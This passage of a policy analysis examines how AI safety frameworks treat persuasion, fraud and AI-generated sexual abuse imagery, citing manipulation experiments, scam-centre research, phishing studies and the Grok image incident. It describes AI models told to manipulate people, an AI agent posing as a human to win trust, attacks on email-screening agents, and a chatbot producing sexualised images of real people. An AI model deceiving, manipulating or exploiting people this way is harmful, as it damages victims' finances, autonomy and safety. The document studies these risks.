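| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Possibly dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets |

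The first three levels describe things that people can already do, so a model that reaches them amplifies persuasion by making it cheap. Only Critical describes an ability that no human has. But OpenAI had promised not to release any model that still rated above Medium after safeguards, so a model could have been held back just for making existing kinds of persuasion cheap.

### Why OpenAI removed it

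OpenAI gave two reasons for removing persuasion in 2025. It believed that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and it pointed to its work on technical standards and state laws for showing where content came from. It also said that the framework covered only risks that met "a specific definition of severe harms", based on casualties and economic damage, and that persuasion did "not fit the criteria for inclusion".

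*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company would no longer assess models for persuasion risks before release. OpenAI still bans using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates covert propaganda campaigns that use them.

OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria, including the net-new test, persuasion failed. Nuclear weapons did not meet the criteria either, but OpenAI kept them as a Research Category. Persuasion could have joined them if it had failed only the net-new test, so its exclusion suggests that OpenAI doubted whether the harm would be severe enough under its definition.

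Mowshowitz, by contrast, could find only one technical explanation for the decision, which was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepted the requirement's purpose, since society can deal with some harms after they start, but he thought it failed for persuasion. People who have been persuaded may not want to undo the result, and a sufficiently persuasive model could convince its users that it was harmless. He also doubted that society could cope with a model at the old Critical level.

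OpenAI's reference to severe harm makes severity a more likely explanation than timing, but it doesn't answer Mowshowitz's objection. A model that could be used as a weapon for controlling nation-states would be a severe risk by almost any standard. OpenAI may have come to think such a model was too remote to plan for, but it did not say so.

Other reactions were mixed. Oren Etzioni, who founded a non-profit that fights AI-manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, said the change ignored people who may be especially vulnerable, such as children and those living under authoritarian governments. An anonymous AI safety researcher called the change reasonable, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and that its risks are less clearly defined than those of a model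 helping with a weapon or a cyberattack.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They argue that outsiders need change logs and reasons to tell a sensible revision from a retreat. OpenAI listed the removal of persuasion in its change log and gave reasons, but they were too brief for an outsider to check its judgment about severity.

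### Google and the EU go the other way

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced in September that Google would test for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches Google's threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result.

Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it would add expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. The framework has no net-new criterion, so an old kind of harm can qualify if AI adds enough of it. Google still calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

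Like OpenAI, Google expects manipulation to do its damage relatively slowly, and it thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Google treats these as reasons not to demand very costly protection against model theft, while OpenAI treated the need for a societal response as a reason to handle persuasion elsewhere. Google still recommends the same security level for manipulation as for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

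The European Union also kept persuasion among the risks it covers. In April 2025, some members of the European Parliament complained that a draft of its code of practice for AI companies had made tests for disinformation voluntary. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the final code requires companies that sign it to assess four risks in every case: harmful manipulation; cyberattack; loss of control; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

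That brought the subject back into OpenAI's official documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document from May 2026, includes influence operations and election interference under harmful manipulation. It also sets a much lower bar for severity. A risk can qualify if a model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in a single incident.

But OpenAI treats manipulation differently from the other three risks. It estimates the probability and severity of those three and divides each into tiers of capability. It has no tiers for manipulation, so it names no level of persuasive ability at which it would have to act. It describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

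A good argument for monitoring is that a propaganda campaign usually needs many messages over weeks or months, which gives a company time to notice it and close the accounts. A single conversation about a pathogen could do its damage before anyone reviewed it. The argument is weaker just before an election, when propaganda has to go undetected only until polling day, and it fails for open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

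### What the experiments compared

Google's main evidence comes from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The experiments tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could change people's minds about public policy, investments and health supplements. The paper defines manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts.

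About a third of the participants read a set of cards that favoured one side. The rest talked with the model for at least five exchanges, and the model had a hidden goal of winning them over. For half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other half, they did not ask for these tactics and told it not to deceive anyone.

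The researchers then measured behaviour as well as opinions. Participants could sign a petition, ask to see an adviser, or give up part of a small bonus to support their choice. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned afterwards.

| Topic | Significant differences from reading the cards |
|---|---|
| Public policy | AI strengthened and reversed more opinions and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but did not clearly increase donations |
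| Investments | AI strengthened and reversed more choices and got more people to stake their bonus, but did not clearly increase requests for advice |
| Health supplements | AI reversed more preferences only when told to manipulate; without that instruction it strengthened fewer preferences than the cards did |

India's results also differed from those of Britain and the United States on nearly every comparison, so an evaluator who tested only American voters could misjudge the risk in other countries.

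In the policy conversations, the model was about equally persuasive whether or not it was told to manipulate, even though it used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when not. Counting tactics would have made the model look more than three times as dangerous when it was told to manipulate. For an evaluator interested in the harm a campaign could do, the change in people's beliefs is a more useful measure.

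Comparing AI with reading cards is also a weak test. It shows that a conversation with AI can persuade people more than some static text, but a political campaign could send a volunteer to talk to them instead. Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) and Schoenegger and colleagues (2026) in which AI models could outperform political consultants and people with a financial incentive to persuade. AI's advantage over human persuaders in those experiments went beyond its lower cost.

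Beating a consultant in an experiment is far from convincing almost anyone to act against their own interests. It also doesn't make a model a "country-wide change agent", who presumably relies on reputation, allies and access to the media as well. The experiments put AI somewhere above OpenAI's old Medium level, but they can't show how close it is to High.

The source of AI's advantage makes the risk harder to define. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded mainly by offering many facts, and that tailoring arguments to the individual had only a small effect. Matz and colleagues (2024) found a larger benefit from messages tailored to a person's psychology, though the two teams defined tailoring differently. If models persuade mainly through facts, the ability that makes them persuasive also makes them useful for teaching. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which talking with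 a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. A safeguard that made models less persuasive in general would also make them less effective for this purpose.

The choice of baseline also matters in tests of persuasion. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model was more effective at manipulation than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models. The model did not reach the level that would trigger a closer review. A company that compared new models only with earlier ones could miss a gradual rise. If each new model were 5% more persuasive than the last, each increase might be too small to detect, but after ten of them the total increase would be 63%.

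### Reaching an audience

Persuasion experiments measure the effect on people who are already listening. Researchers pay participants to finish the conversation, and in Akbulut and colleagues' studies participants could not leave the browser window to look for opposing arguments. Someone running a real influence operation, a covert campaign to sway public opinion, has to find an audience and hold its attention while others argue back.

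Propaganda that reaches a large audience may not change people's minds. Facebook estimated in 2017 that posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts, might have reached 126 million Americans around the 2016 election. Eady and colleagues, writing in *Nature Communications* in 2023, compared Twitter users' exposure to the agency's accounts with their answers to surveys. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and they found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

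Early operations that used AI had trouble reaching people. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert campaigns that had used its models for work such as writing comments and translating articles, and said that none appeared to have gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and it has an interest in describing them as ineffective. The campaigns also used AI mainly to write more posts, which was never the hardest part of propaganda. They are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the same groups could hold millions of private conversations.

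The harm a persuasive model can do depends heavily on how many people will talk to it, as a calculation shows, again with invented numbers. Suppose that a conversation with AI changes one person's mind in twenty. If a campaign contacts a million strangers and one in a thousand stays to talk, it changes 50 minds. If it can steer an assistant that a million people already consult, and half of them discuss the subject with it, it changes 25,000. The model is equally persuasive in both cases, so a company that tests only the model would rate them the same, although the second changes 500 times as many minds and requires control over a trusted product.

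### Is mass conversation net new?

Talking to voters one at a time is an old method, but it has always been expensive. Suppose a paid canvasser costs $200 a day and has 20 conversations. Ten million conversations would cost $100 million and take 10,000 canvassers 50 days. If an AI conversation cost 10 cents, the same campaign would cost $1 million and need hardly any staff.

A rich government or a national party could have done this without AI, but a small group with $1 million could not. The campaign is net new under OpenAI's definition because of who runs it and what it costs. A campaign of a billion conversations would probably be net new because of its scale alone. Persuasion meets the definition about as easily as a novice's biological weapon does.

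OpenAI's definition of severity is a much bigger obstacle. If the campaign changed one vote in 200, it would move 50,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. But a stolen election is neither a death nor a financial loss, so the definition doesn't count it until someone connects it to a war, an economic crisis or some other measurable disaster. Koessler and colleagues warn about harms like this, which are hard to express in common units.

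Some persuasion could still meet the definition. If a campaign convinced a million people to refuse a vaccine that would have lowered each person's risk of death by 3 in 1,000, about 3,000 more people would die, which is enough to meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. But the deaths would be spread over months, each person would have made their own decision, and many would have heard the same claims from friends or politicians. Investigators could establish that thousands had died unvaccinated without being able to tell how many of them AI had persuaded.

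The vaccine campaign might also fail the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. The deaths can't be undone, but health officials would have months to respond. An election might meet it, because even if opinion shifts slowly, the result arrives in a single night and is rarely reversed. Whether persuasion meets the requirement depends on whether an evaluator describes the harm as the gradual change in people's beliefs or as the decision they finally make.

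## Scams and fraud at much lower cost

Meta's 2026 framework lists fraud among its catastrophic outcomes, alongside biological weapons, even though fraud looks like a purely amplified harm, since it existed long before computers. The listed outcome is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through "scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams".

Fraud can meet Meta's net-new criterion without involving a new kind of lie, because the criterion includes a cost qualifier. In Meta's threat scenario, AI automates scams for much less money or time than criminals would need without it. The AI might choose victims, write messages, keep up conversations, run tens of thousands of fake accounts and move the stolen money.

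Meta's other criteria are harder to satisfy. A long scam takes weeks, so its harm is hardly instantaneous, though victims seldom recover their money. Meta also does not say how large a "significant" loss is or over what period it counts. OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars would exclude fraud at close to its reported level. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people reported losing $17.7 billion to online fraud in 2025, so reported losses would have to grow more than tenfold to reach that threshold.

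Cost is also a loose test of whether a harm is new, because any saving makes an old crime count as new "for that cost". The economics of fraud suggest a stricter test.

### When a victim becomes worth the trouble

A criminal who wants to make a profit will try a target when

$$p \times G > c$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $G$ is the gain from a success and $c$ is the cost of trying. People for whom $p \times G$ is less than $c$ are safe because they are too poor or too wary to repay the effort.

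Scam centres already sort people this way. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from criminal compounds in South-East Asia, most of them trafficking survivors. The compounds run romance-baiting scams, in which a worker befriends or courts someone by text for weeks before a senior colleague steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Workers ask early on about a target's job, family and investment experience, and they drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep raising doubts.

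Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang can choose between two populations.

| Invented population | People | Chance of success | Gain per success | Expected gain per person tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy | 100,000 | 1 in 100 | $50,000 | $500 |
| Modest | 10,000,000 | 1 in 100 | $2,000 | $20 |

If weeks of human conversation cost $100 per target, the gang makes $400 on the average wealthy target but would lose $80 on the average modest one, so it leaves the second group alone. If AI can hold the same conversation for $5, the gang makes an average of $15 on each modest target and goes after all ten million. The number of victims rises from 1,000 to 101,000, and total losses rise from $50 million to $250 million, even though the AI is no more persuasive than the workers it replaced.

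A fall in cost matters most when it crosses the break-even point. A fall from $100 to $25 makes the gang richer but leaves the modest group safe, while a further fall to $15 exposes ten million people. Real populations aren't divided so neatly, so a falling cost would usually expose people gradually, and fastest where many of them are close to the break-even point.

The break-even point is a firmer basis for the cost qualifier. An evaluator could count a cheaper attack as a new threat only if the lower price makes a large group of people profitable to attack for the first time. The gang could always have spent $1 billion on human conversations to steal $200 million from the modest group, but it would have lost $800 million.

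### Personalised phishing without the labour

Phishing messages trick people into giving away passwords or money. Tailoring them to each victim used to take a person's time. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) automated that work in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, using public Instagram posts from 200 people. Their models wrote some 18,000 emails. They found that about ten posts per person were enough to tailor the messages.

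If each email cost one cent to write (an invented figure), a criminal who gains $100 from each success would break even if one email in 10,000 worked. Someone who earns $12 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each email would need three in 100 to work to break even. These figures exclude the cost of sending the emails, getting past spam filters and collecting the money.

People in a user study found the AI emails more convincing and less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry collection. But Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues never sent any emails to targets, so their study can't show how many people would have fallen for them.

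*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside the university worked as well as emails by communications professionals. Matching skilled writers is enough to change the economics of scams if the AI costs much less.

*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, cites a higher figure, a 46.67% click rate for emails by AI agents that research their targets. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) puts people's usual susceptibility in phishing simulations at roughly 9% to 20%. These figures come from different people, emails and settings, so they don't show that AI more than doubles the success rate. The university study is better evidence because it compared AI with professionals directly.

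### A week of friendly messages

Long scams require the scammer to build trust. To test whether AI could do this, Gressel and colleagues asked volunteers to exchange messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers thought both partners were people, but one was an AI agent that added typing delays and small mistakes to its messages. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

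Of the 22 people who finished, 46% complied with the AI's request and 18% with the human's. They also reported trusting the AI more.

The percentages amount to about ten people against four. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, while real scam workers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle game, which could explain part of the gap. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. The experiment is weak evidence that AI would do better than scam workers, but it makes it plausible that AI could replace them, and the break-even argument only requires that AI do so at a lower price.

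Scam operations have a lot of labour that AI could replace. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of staff worked on first contact and trust-building. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, for instance to polish messages, translate them or draft replies. But none reported that AI had taken over the whole trust-building stage, and insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for AI to do it. Gressel and colleagues expect falling AI prices and police raids on compounds to change that.

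### Tests of the models themselves

*An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports less cause for alarm. AISI tested 14 text models on romance scams, identity theft and CEO impersonation. In more than 20,000 runs, 88.5% of responses contained little that a criminal could use directly. Only 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and almost all of those came from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. Larger and newer models did not give noticeably more help.

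AISI compared how well models gathered information with a basic web search, and didn't test synthetic voices or video. A web search is a sensible baseline for a beginner who doesn't know how to run a scam, but a scam centre already has scripts and training and wants cheaper labour from AI. Much of that labour is translating and writing friendly replies, which a model has no obvious reason to refuse. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations through three companies' content filters, which correctly identified none of them.

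Meta applied its fraud outcome to a real model in April 2026. For the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, an outside firm, Charlemagne Labs, analysed the costs and steps of several kinds of scam. The firm found that AI could help criminals most with steps other than conversation, such as hacking and researching targets.

Charlemagne Labs also supplied a conversation test with 852 scenarios, in which Muse Spark tried to manipulate a simulated victim instructed to be sceptical. Another model scored how believable and consistent the attacker was and how long it stayed plausible. Muse Spark scored 57.3 out of 100, compared with 54.0 for the best of four open-weight models. Meta concluded that such a small gain would not produce the "step change" in scale that its fraud outcome requires.

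Meta was right to ask whether the economics of scams would change. But its report gives no cost per target, so outsiders can't judge how close criminals are to a new break-even point. A model that cost a tenth as much to run might matter more than one that scored three points higher.

### Why loss totals do not show AI's share

Losses reported to the FBI rose 26% in 2025, from $16.6 billion to $20.9 billion. Investment scams accounted for $8.6 billion. The FBI connected 4.3% of all losses to AI, but that figure leaves out cases in which victims never noticed the use of AI.

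Better detection would raise that share without showing how much AI added to the losses. People reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams, which the FBI attributes largely to organised crime in South-East Asia. If every scam centre there uses ChatGPT as Gressel and colleagues' interviewees did, AI played some part in most of those losses, and the AI-linked total would be several times the FBI's $893 million. But workers who polished their messages with ChatGPT might have stolen the same money without it.

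The trend is no more informative, because the FBI began counting AI-linked complaints separately only in 2025 and has no earlier figure to compare. Total losses can also rise because gangs recruit more workers or more victims come forward. Phishing complaints fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025 even as AI made phishing cheaper, but this drop doesn't show that AI reduces phishing.

Researchers could learn more by comparing groups that AI reached at different times. For example, if models became fluent in one language a year before another, fraud against speakers of the first should rise earlier. Researchers would still have to rule out other reasons for gangs to start targeting those speakers.

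### When more of the same becomes something new

New classes of victim would be one sign of a change in kind. If the break-even argument is right, there should be more victims with smaller losses. The FBI's figures for investment scams are only weak evidence of this. Complaints rose 52% between 2024 and 2025, while the average loss fell from about $137,000 to $119,000. But the average was only $115,000 in 2023, so 2024 may have been an unusual year. A few huge losses can also distort an average. The median loss, or victims' incomes and languages, would be more useful.

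Scams may also target AI agents. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* tested agents that decide whether emails are safe and found that, with the worst instructions, they could fail more than 97% of the time. These agents are a new target under any definition because they did not exist before, although better instructions may protect them.

Loss of trust in a channel such as voice calls may also be a new harm. Suppose that 1,000 people a day receive a real call from a relative in trouble and ten receive a convincing fake. Anyone who believes the voice will be right 99% of the time. If voice cloning raises the number of fakes to 1,000, believers will be right only half the time, and some people will start to ignore real calls for help. There is a good case that this loss of trust is a new harm because it affects people whom no criminal has contacted. It also wouldn't appear in fraud totals.

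The FBI's data show little sign that this has happened to phone calls. In 2025, victims reported losing just over $5 million to AI-linked scams that imitate a loved one in distress. Video calls may be more affected. At least three quarters of the 34 recent insiders described the use of synthetic faces or voices, including short video calls with a swapped face to reassure a doubtful target. A victim who asks for a call as a precaution may therefore become more convinced.

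Fraud could also change in nature if criminals move money faster than anyone can stop it. The FBI describes thefts from hijacked accounts in which criminals make 50 or more simultaneous transfers to accounts at several banks. It does not say that AI carried them out, but Meta worries about AI that could manage such transfers with little human help. If a bank needs an hour to freeze an account, thieves who cut their time from five hours to ten minutes would finish before the bank could stop them.

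Romance-baiting scams don't pass this test, because outsiders have weeks to intervene. In 2025 an FBI operation contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom did not yet know they were being cheated. Victims who learn of the fraud partway through can still keep their remaining savings.

Defenders can also use AI, so any advantage it gives scammers may not last. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 43 experts on online harms, including scams. The experts expected attackers to outpace existing defences at first, but AI to strengthen those defences later. Even if they are right, people could lose their savings before the defences improve.

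### Moving the money

Sceptics can reply that fraud depends on more than conversation. Criminals also have to collect payment, find people whose bank accounts can receive it and launder the proceeds. Meta describes manual work as a bottleneck in moving money. The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed said senior staff handle the final extraction because a mistake could waste weeks of work.

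These limits can restore the protection that cheap conversation removes. Suppose that collecting and laundering the money costs the invented gang $1,600 per theft. The gang then makes only $400 from a modest victim, or $4 for each person it tries, so it loses money if each conversation costs $5. And if it can launder the money from only 5,000 thefts, it can't profit from all 101,000 victims, however little the AI conversations cost.

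A case in the FBI's report shows how the shortage of accounts can hurt criminals. In March 2025 an elderly person in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the FBI had the bank freeze it. The account's owner, a victim of another scam, had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The next month, fraudsters tricked a city government in Oregon into sending more than $6 million to the same account, and the earlier freeze helped its bank recall the money. Criminals with plenty of accounts would have had little reason to reuse that one.

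But freezes affect only a small share of the money lost to fraud. In 2025 the FBI froze $679 million, which was 58% of the money in the cases where it used this procedure but less than 4% of all reported fraud losses. More than half of reported losses, $11.4 billion, came from complaints involving cryptocurrency, which victims can send without going through the criminal's bank. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered over $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. The need to launder money may limit a small gang, but large gangs can evidently launder very large sums.

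AI might also ease the shortage of accounts. The account owner in the Missouri case was also a scam victim, so an AI system that can deceive investors might be able to deceive people into carrying money too. Evaluators therefore need to test whether an AI agent can open accounts, recruit their owners and move funds, as well as how persuasive it is. Meta lists automated account management and money movement among the abilities that could lead to its fraud outcome. It has already set a pass mark for its simple hacking puzzles, but it plans to set thresholds for these abilities after studying each bottleneck.

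## Synthetic sexual abuse imagery and the limits of existing defences

Most amplified harms already have defenders, such as banks that freeze stolen money, police who arrest scammers and email providers that block phishing messages. AI developers therefore have a reason to give these harms lower priority. This was part of OpenAI's reasoning when it dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and pointed to society-level solutions. The reasoning holds only if existing defences keep working as AI increases the number of attacks. That is plausible for some crimes, but less so for AI-generated sexual images of children, or of adults who have not consented. Neither Meta's nor OpenAI's safety framework lists such images as a harm it covers.

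### Six steps for judging added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that asks what existing defences can do without assuming that they are enough. They designed it for open-weight models, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, but most of it applies to any AI system. An evaluator works through six steps:

1. **Threat.** Describe who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
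2. **Existing risk.** Establish how common the harm is without the model.
3. **Existing defences.** List the technical and legal protections already in place.
4. **Marginal risk.** Look for evidence of what the model adds, given that risk and those defences.
5. **New defences.** Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. **Uncertainty.** State the assumptions behind the answers.

The method gave very different results for phishing and child sexual abuse imagery, two crimes that predate AI. Filters in email services and operating systems already catch phishing messages, whether a person or an AI wrote them. But Kapoor and colleagues warned that AI-generated child abuse imagery might overwhelm the police. Cost probably explains much of the difference, because a company can filter ten times as many emails for little extra money, while reviewing ten times as many suspected abuse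 images takes many more people. Filters can also miss scammers who befriend victims in private chats and never send an email.

Kapoor and colleagues looked more closely at digitally altered intimate images of real people. People made such images with Photoshop long before today's models existed, and by 2020 a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But anyone with an open-weight image model can adapt it to depict a particular person, and once they share the adapted version, others can use it without any skill. Such models run on a laptop or even a phone, so nobody can realistically recall them. Authorities can still go after sites that distribute the adapted models, and platforms can take images down, but neither measure reaches encrypted chats. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open-weight models added considerable risk and that good defences would be hard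 to find.

### What the evidence lacked in 2024

The same team checked seven published studies, each about a different kind of misuse, against the six steps. Six were incomplete, including those on biological weapons, phishing and hacking. The biosecurity study, for example, had shown that a language model could provide accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but much of that information was already online. Kapoor and colleagues judged these studies insufficient to show that open-weight models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong.

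This result was awkward for anyone who prioritised net-new harms. In early 2024, the evidence that AI had worsened intimate-image abuse was stronger than the evidence that it had made a biological attack more likely.

The evidence on biology has improved since then. Researchers have run randomised trials with novices, with mixed results, and in September 2026 Anthropic judged that one of its models had crossed its threshold for helping them. The judgment on hacking now looks weaker. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues thought automated searches for software flaws added little risk, and knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open-weight model in this way. By August 2026 one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face. Both companies' models are closed, however, so these developments are better evidence of what AI can do than of what publishing a model's weights adds.

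### What the abuse-imagery counts include

The largest figures come from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the American tip line for suspected child sexual exploitation. According to its *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports with a link to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of these reports were unrelated to AI-generated images, so the twentyfold rise from 2024 to 2025 does not show a twentyfold increase in such images.

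| AI-related reports to NCMEC, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI services, with no information that anyone could act on | 1.1 million |
| Users submitting or altering an abuse file with AI, without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little detail to tell what it was | More than 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and a prompt | More than 30,000 |
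| Abuse material that companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |

None of the 380,000 reports Amazon filed in the first half of 2025 concerned an AI-generated image, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Amazon had been scanning data for training its AI models and comparing the files with a database of known abuse images of real victims. Companies tick the same "Generative AI" box for known images found in training data and for AI-generated ones, and for months journalists and politicians mistook the total for a count of synthetic images. Many of Amazon's reports may not have involved abuse. The company told reporters that it deliberately scanned too broadly and got many false positives, according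 to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026).

Reports of people generating or possessing AI-made material are a tiny part of the 21.3 million reports in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). They also undercount the problem. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the reporting companies had labelled only about 11,000.

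The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, counts material that its analysts have assessed as illegal. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports 4,586 realistic AI-generated still images in 2025, or 1% of all the abuse images IWF recorded. Videos grew much faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, according to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026). IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a 14% rise in images and videos combined. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives a 154% rise in a count of reports, each of which can contain many files.

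| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |
| Realistic AI videos | 13 | 3,440 | Up about 260-fold |
| Realistic AI images and videos together | About 7,040 | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| Realistic AI still images | About 7,030 | 4,586 | Down about 35% |

The approximate figures for 2024, derived from the 14% rise, imply that the number of still images fell by about a third in the year when videos rose sharply. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF then found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, about 40% more than in all of 2025. None of these figures measures how much material exists, because the IWF can count only what its analysts see.

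Report Remove, a British service, helps children get intimate images of themselves taken offline. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports in which children believed someone had faked the image, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of the fakes may have come from ordinary editing software. Most children who find such an image may never report it, so the true number could be much higher.

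### How a small rise causes overload

These totals don't show whether investigators can cope. Suppose a hypothetical police unit can review 1,000 reports a day and receives 950. If AI raises the number received by 10%, to 1,045, the unit leaves 45 reports unreviewed every day. After a year it has a backlog of 16,425, which keeps growing until the unit gains capacity or reports decline. A unit with the same capacity that received 700 reports a day could absorb a 10% rise without a backlog.

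The overloaded unit can hire more reviewers, but a small increase won't help much. With 5% more, it could handle 1,050 reports a day, which would stop the backlog from growing but take nine years to clear it. With 10% more, clearing the backlog would take about ten months.

AI can also cause overload by making each report harder to assess. IWF analysts used to recognise many synthetic images by their glossy, airbrushed look, but in 2025 they saw more that resembled ordinary, badly lit photographs. Investigators who can't tell whether an image shows a real child have to find out, because that child may be in danger. If this work added 10% to the average time per report, the invented unit could review only 909 reports a day and would fall behind even if it received only the original 950.

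IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* (2026) reports researchers' warnings that AI is overwhelming investigators. The hotlines' counts can't confirm this because they record how much material arrives, not how long it waits. Synthetic images made up 1% of the images the IWF recorded in 2025, so their number alone would overload an organisation only if it was already very close to its limit. Longer checks are a more plausible cause of trouble at that level.

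Amazon's AI services sent NCMEC an average of 84 reports a day in 2024 and more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025. This well-documented surge came from the company trying to be careful, but it did not include the files or explain how it had found them. AI can therefore add to investigators' work even when nobody has used it to make an image.

### Grok and the speed of a response

On 29 December 2025, the social network X introduced a feature for editing photographs with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) describes how users could alter pictures of real people by typing requests such as "put her in a bikini".

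The New York Times (2026) estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, over a period that The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives as nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a sample of 20,000 images to estimate a total of about three million sexualised images of men, women and children over eleven days. It counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, so its total is not a count of illegal images. Even the lower estimate comes to 200,000 images a day, about twice the total that Kapoor and colleagues reported for the Telegram bot.

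X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and restricted edits that undress people on 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The campaign group estimated that about 23,000 of the images were of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the images of children in the sample were still accessible on 15 January, and that some images stayed online at their direct addresses after X removed the posts.

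Governments reacted quickly too. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, with the power to fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that it was still gathering evidence in October and had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. A regulator has to hear the company's side before it imposes a penalty, so a fair process involves some delay.

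The companies could change the product within days, while the legal case was still unfinished after nine months. X imposed its stricter limits two days after Ofcom opened its investigation, so pressure from governments probably helped. But the misuse was easy to foresee. Before the launch, a tester with a photograph of a consenting adult could have found out in minutes whether Grok would undress people on request. *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?* (Fedorczyk, 2026) argues that developers must build safeguards in from the start.

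### Does outside help make testing less useful?

Institutions can do things that developers can't, such as search a suspect's home or order a company to delete an image. Lawmakers can also adapt the rules to new tools. Britain treats a realistic AI-generated abuse image like a photograph, which lets the IWF add it to the lists that help companies find and remove copies. Britain has also criminalised adapting an AI model to produce such images and distributing the adapted model. But Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* points out that the Online Safety Act, under which Ofcom is investigating X, doesn't cover certain standalone chatbots.

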